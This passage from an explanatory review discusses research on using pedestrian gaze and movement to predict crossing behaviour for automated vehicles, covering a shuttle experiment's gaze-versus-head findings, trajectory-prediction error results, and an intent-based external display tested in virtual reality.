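These scores probably make the task look easier than it is on the street. Four online workers judged each person from the picture, and the researchers kept a label only if at least three agreed, which removed the most ambiguous cases. The workers also could not see where the person's eyes really pointed, so a high score means the software agrees with people looking at the same picture, not necessarily with an eye tracker.

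The headset in Li and colleagues' shuttle experiment recorded both head and eye direction, so the results show when head direction is a poor substitute for gaze. When the shuttle came from ahead, participants' eyes and heads pointed in nearly the same direction. When it came from behind the shoulder, some people turned their heads towards it, while others kept their heads pointed well short of it and moved their eyes the rest of the way. A camera that relied on head direction could miss many of the looks that people completed with their eyes. Li and colleagues expect the difference between head and eye direction to be larger on real streets, because a headset's narrow view makes people move their eyes less.

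A vehicle would also have to turn these judgments into a duration by adding up the moments when the pedestrian seemed to be looking. It could start only once she was close enough for it to judge her gaze, so it would underestimate how long pedestrians had looked if they began watching from far away. These may be the most cautious pedestrians.

### Predicting where a pedestrian will walk

Gaze may be more useful for predicting movement, because people tend to look where they are about to go or at something they are about to avoid. Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict where their participants would be over the next two seconds from the previous two seconds of data. The basic version used the person's path, speed and distance from the shuttles. They then added other information and measured how far the predicted position was from the real one after two seconds.

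| Information added | Error after two seconds | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 cm | |
| Yes-or-no label for looking at a shuttle | 24.1 cm | +0.9% |
| Head direction | 23.2 cm | −3.0% |
| Gaze direction | 23.0 cm | −4.0% |
| Context | 22.7 cm | −5.2% |
| Gaze direction and context | 21.9 cm | −8.5% |

Context means the approach angle, whether the shuttle would yield, whether it had a display, and whether a second shuttle followed. A real vehicle would have most of this information without pointing a camera at the pedestrian's face.

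Using gaze to predict where a pedestrian will walk doesn't require any claim about why she is looking. If pedestrians who look left usually walk left afterwards, the network can use that pattern whether they are frightened, curious or bored. The researchers can also check every prediction against where the pedestrian went, but to check an estimate of trust they would have to ask her, and Li and colleagues asked about trust only once, after all the trials.

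The result for the yes-or-no label is the most relevant to gaze duration, because gaze duration is such a label added up over time. The network received the labels for two seconds, so it could in principle have worked out how long the person had looked at the shuttles in that period, but its predictions did not improve. Li and colleagues suggest that the label leaves out the direction and speed of the eyes between looks, as well as looks that land just beside a shuttle. Belkada and colleagues' software also produces a yes-or-no label.

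Gaze improved the predictions, but only slightly. Gaze direction alone reduced the error by less than one centimetre, and adding it to context reduced the error by about 0.8 centimetres. The figures in the table are for the best of several ways of encoding gaze direction. When the researchers measured it relative to the person's walking direction instead, gaze alone reduced the error by 2.6%. An average improvement of about a centimetre is unlikely to change whether a vehicle brakes, although the benefit may be larger at critical moments. Li and colleagues show examples in which gaze and context helped the network anticipate that someone was about to hesitate, and others in which the same information made the prediction worse, usually when the person changed course suddenly.

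Gaze helped most when the shuttle came from behind the shoulder, cutting the error by 5.4%, compared with 2.7% when it came from the side. A vehicle's cameras would have trouble using this advantage, because that is the angle at which people's heads and eyes differ most in direction. Li and colleagues also measured gaze with an eye tracker inside a headset, and they know of no public data that combine precise gaze with pedestrians' paths around real automated vehicles.

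### Displays that respond to movement

Recent displays that respond to pedestrians do not necessarily use gaze. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, built one that lights up only when the car and the pedestrian seem to be waiting for each other or both seem about to go. It works from their positions and speeds. The central quantity is the acceleration the pedestrian would need to reach the point where their paths cross at the same moment as the car:

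a = 2(d − vT) ÷ T²

Here d is her distance from that point, v is her speed, and T is the time the car needs to get there. If she is three metres away, walking at one metre per second, and the car is four seconds away, a is −0.125 metres per second squared. She would have to slow down to meet the car, so she will probably cross first. If the car is two seconds away, a is +0.5, so she will probably let it pass.

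Sun and colleagues set the boundary between the two cases using 275 encounters filmed by drones at intersections. This boundary correctly classified who would go first about 95% of the time, but that figure counts many moments within each encounter, including late ones when the answer is fairly obvious. They do the same calculation for the car and combine the two results into a score. A low score means that the two intentions conflict, and the display then shows "WALK" or "DON'T WALK".

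In the virtual reality test, 32 people crossed in front of an automated car while a conventional car approached in the other lane. The table covers the crossings in which the automated car yielded. The last column is approximate because it divides average gaze duration by average encounter length.

| Display | Length of encounter | Gaze duration | Hesitation time | Gaze share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
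| None | 10.1 s | 5.8 s | 5.6 s | 58% |
| "WALK" from 25 metres away | 8.8 s | 5.0 s | 4.2 s | 57% |
| "WALK" when intentions conflict | 7.6 s | 4.2 s | 3.5 s | 55% |

Sun and colleagues interpret the shorter gaze as less distraction. But people looked at the car for a nearly constant share of the encounter, so most of the reduction came from shorter encounters, as it did with Li and colleagues' yielding shuttles. The adaptive display came on in all of these crossings, so its advantage over the fixed one must have come from its timing. When the car did not yield, the display came on in only 17 of 32 crossings.

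Participants also reported paying less attention to their surroundings with the fixed display (6.3 out of 10) than with no display (7.3), which is worrying when a second car is approaching. With the adaptive display, the rating was 7.0.

A pedestrian's movement is least useful for judging her intent when she is standing still. Her speed is then zero, so the formula always gives a positive value, as if she meant to let the car pass. This caused no trouble in the experiment because Sun and colleagues told participants to cross as quickly as they safely could, so anyone standing at the kerb was waiting to cross. On a real street, she might be waiting for a friend, and a car that slowed near her could signal her to walk when she didn't want to. If she keeps glancing at the car, she is more likely to want to cross. The car could use her glances without estimating whether she trusts it, and a mistake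 would do little harm as long as the car still stopped whenever she stepped out.
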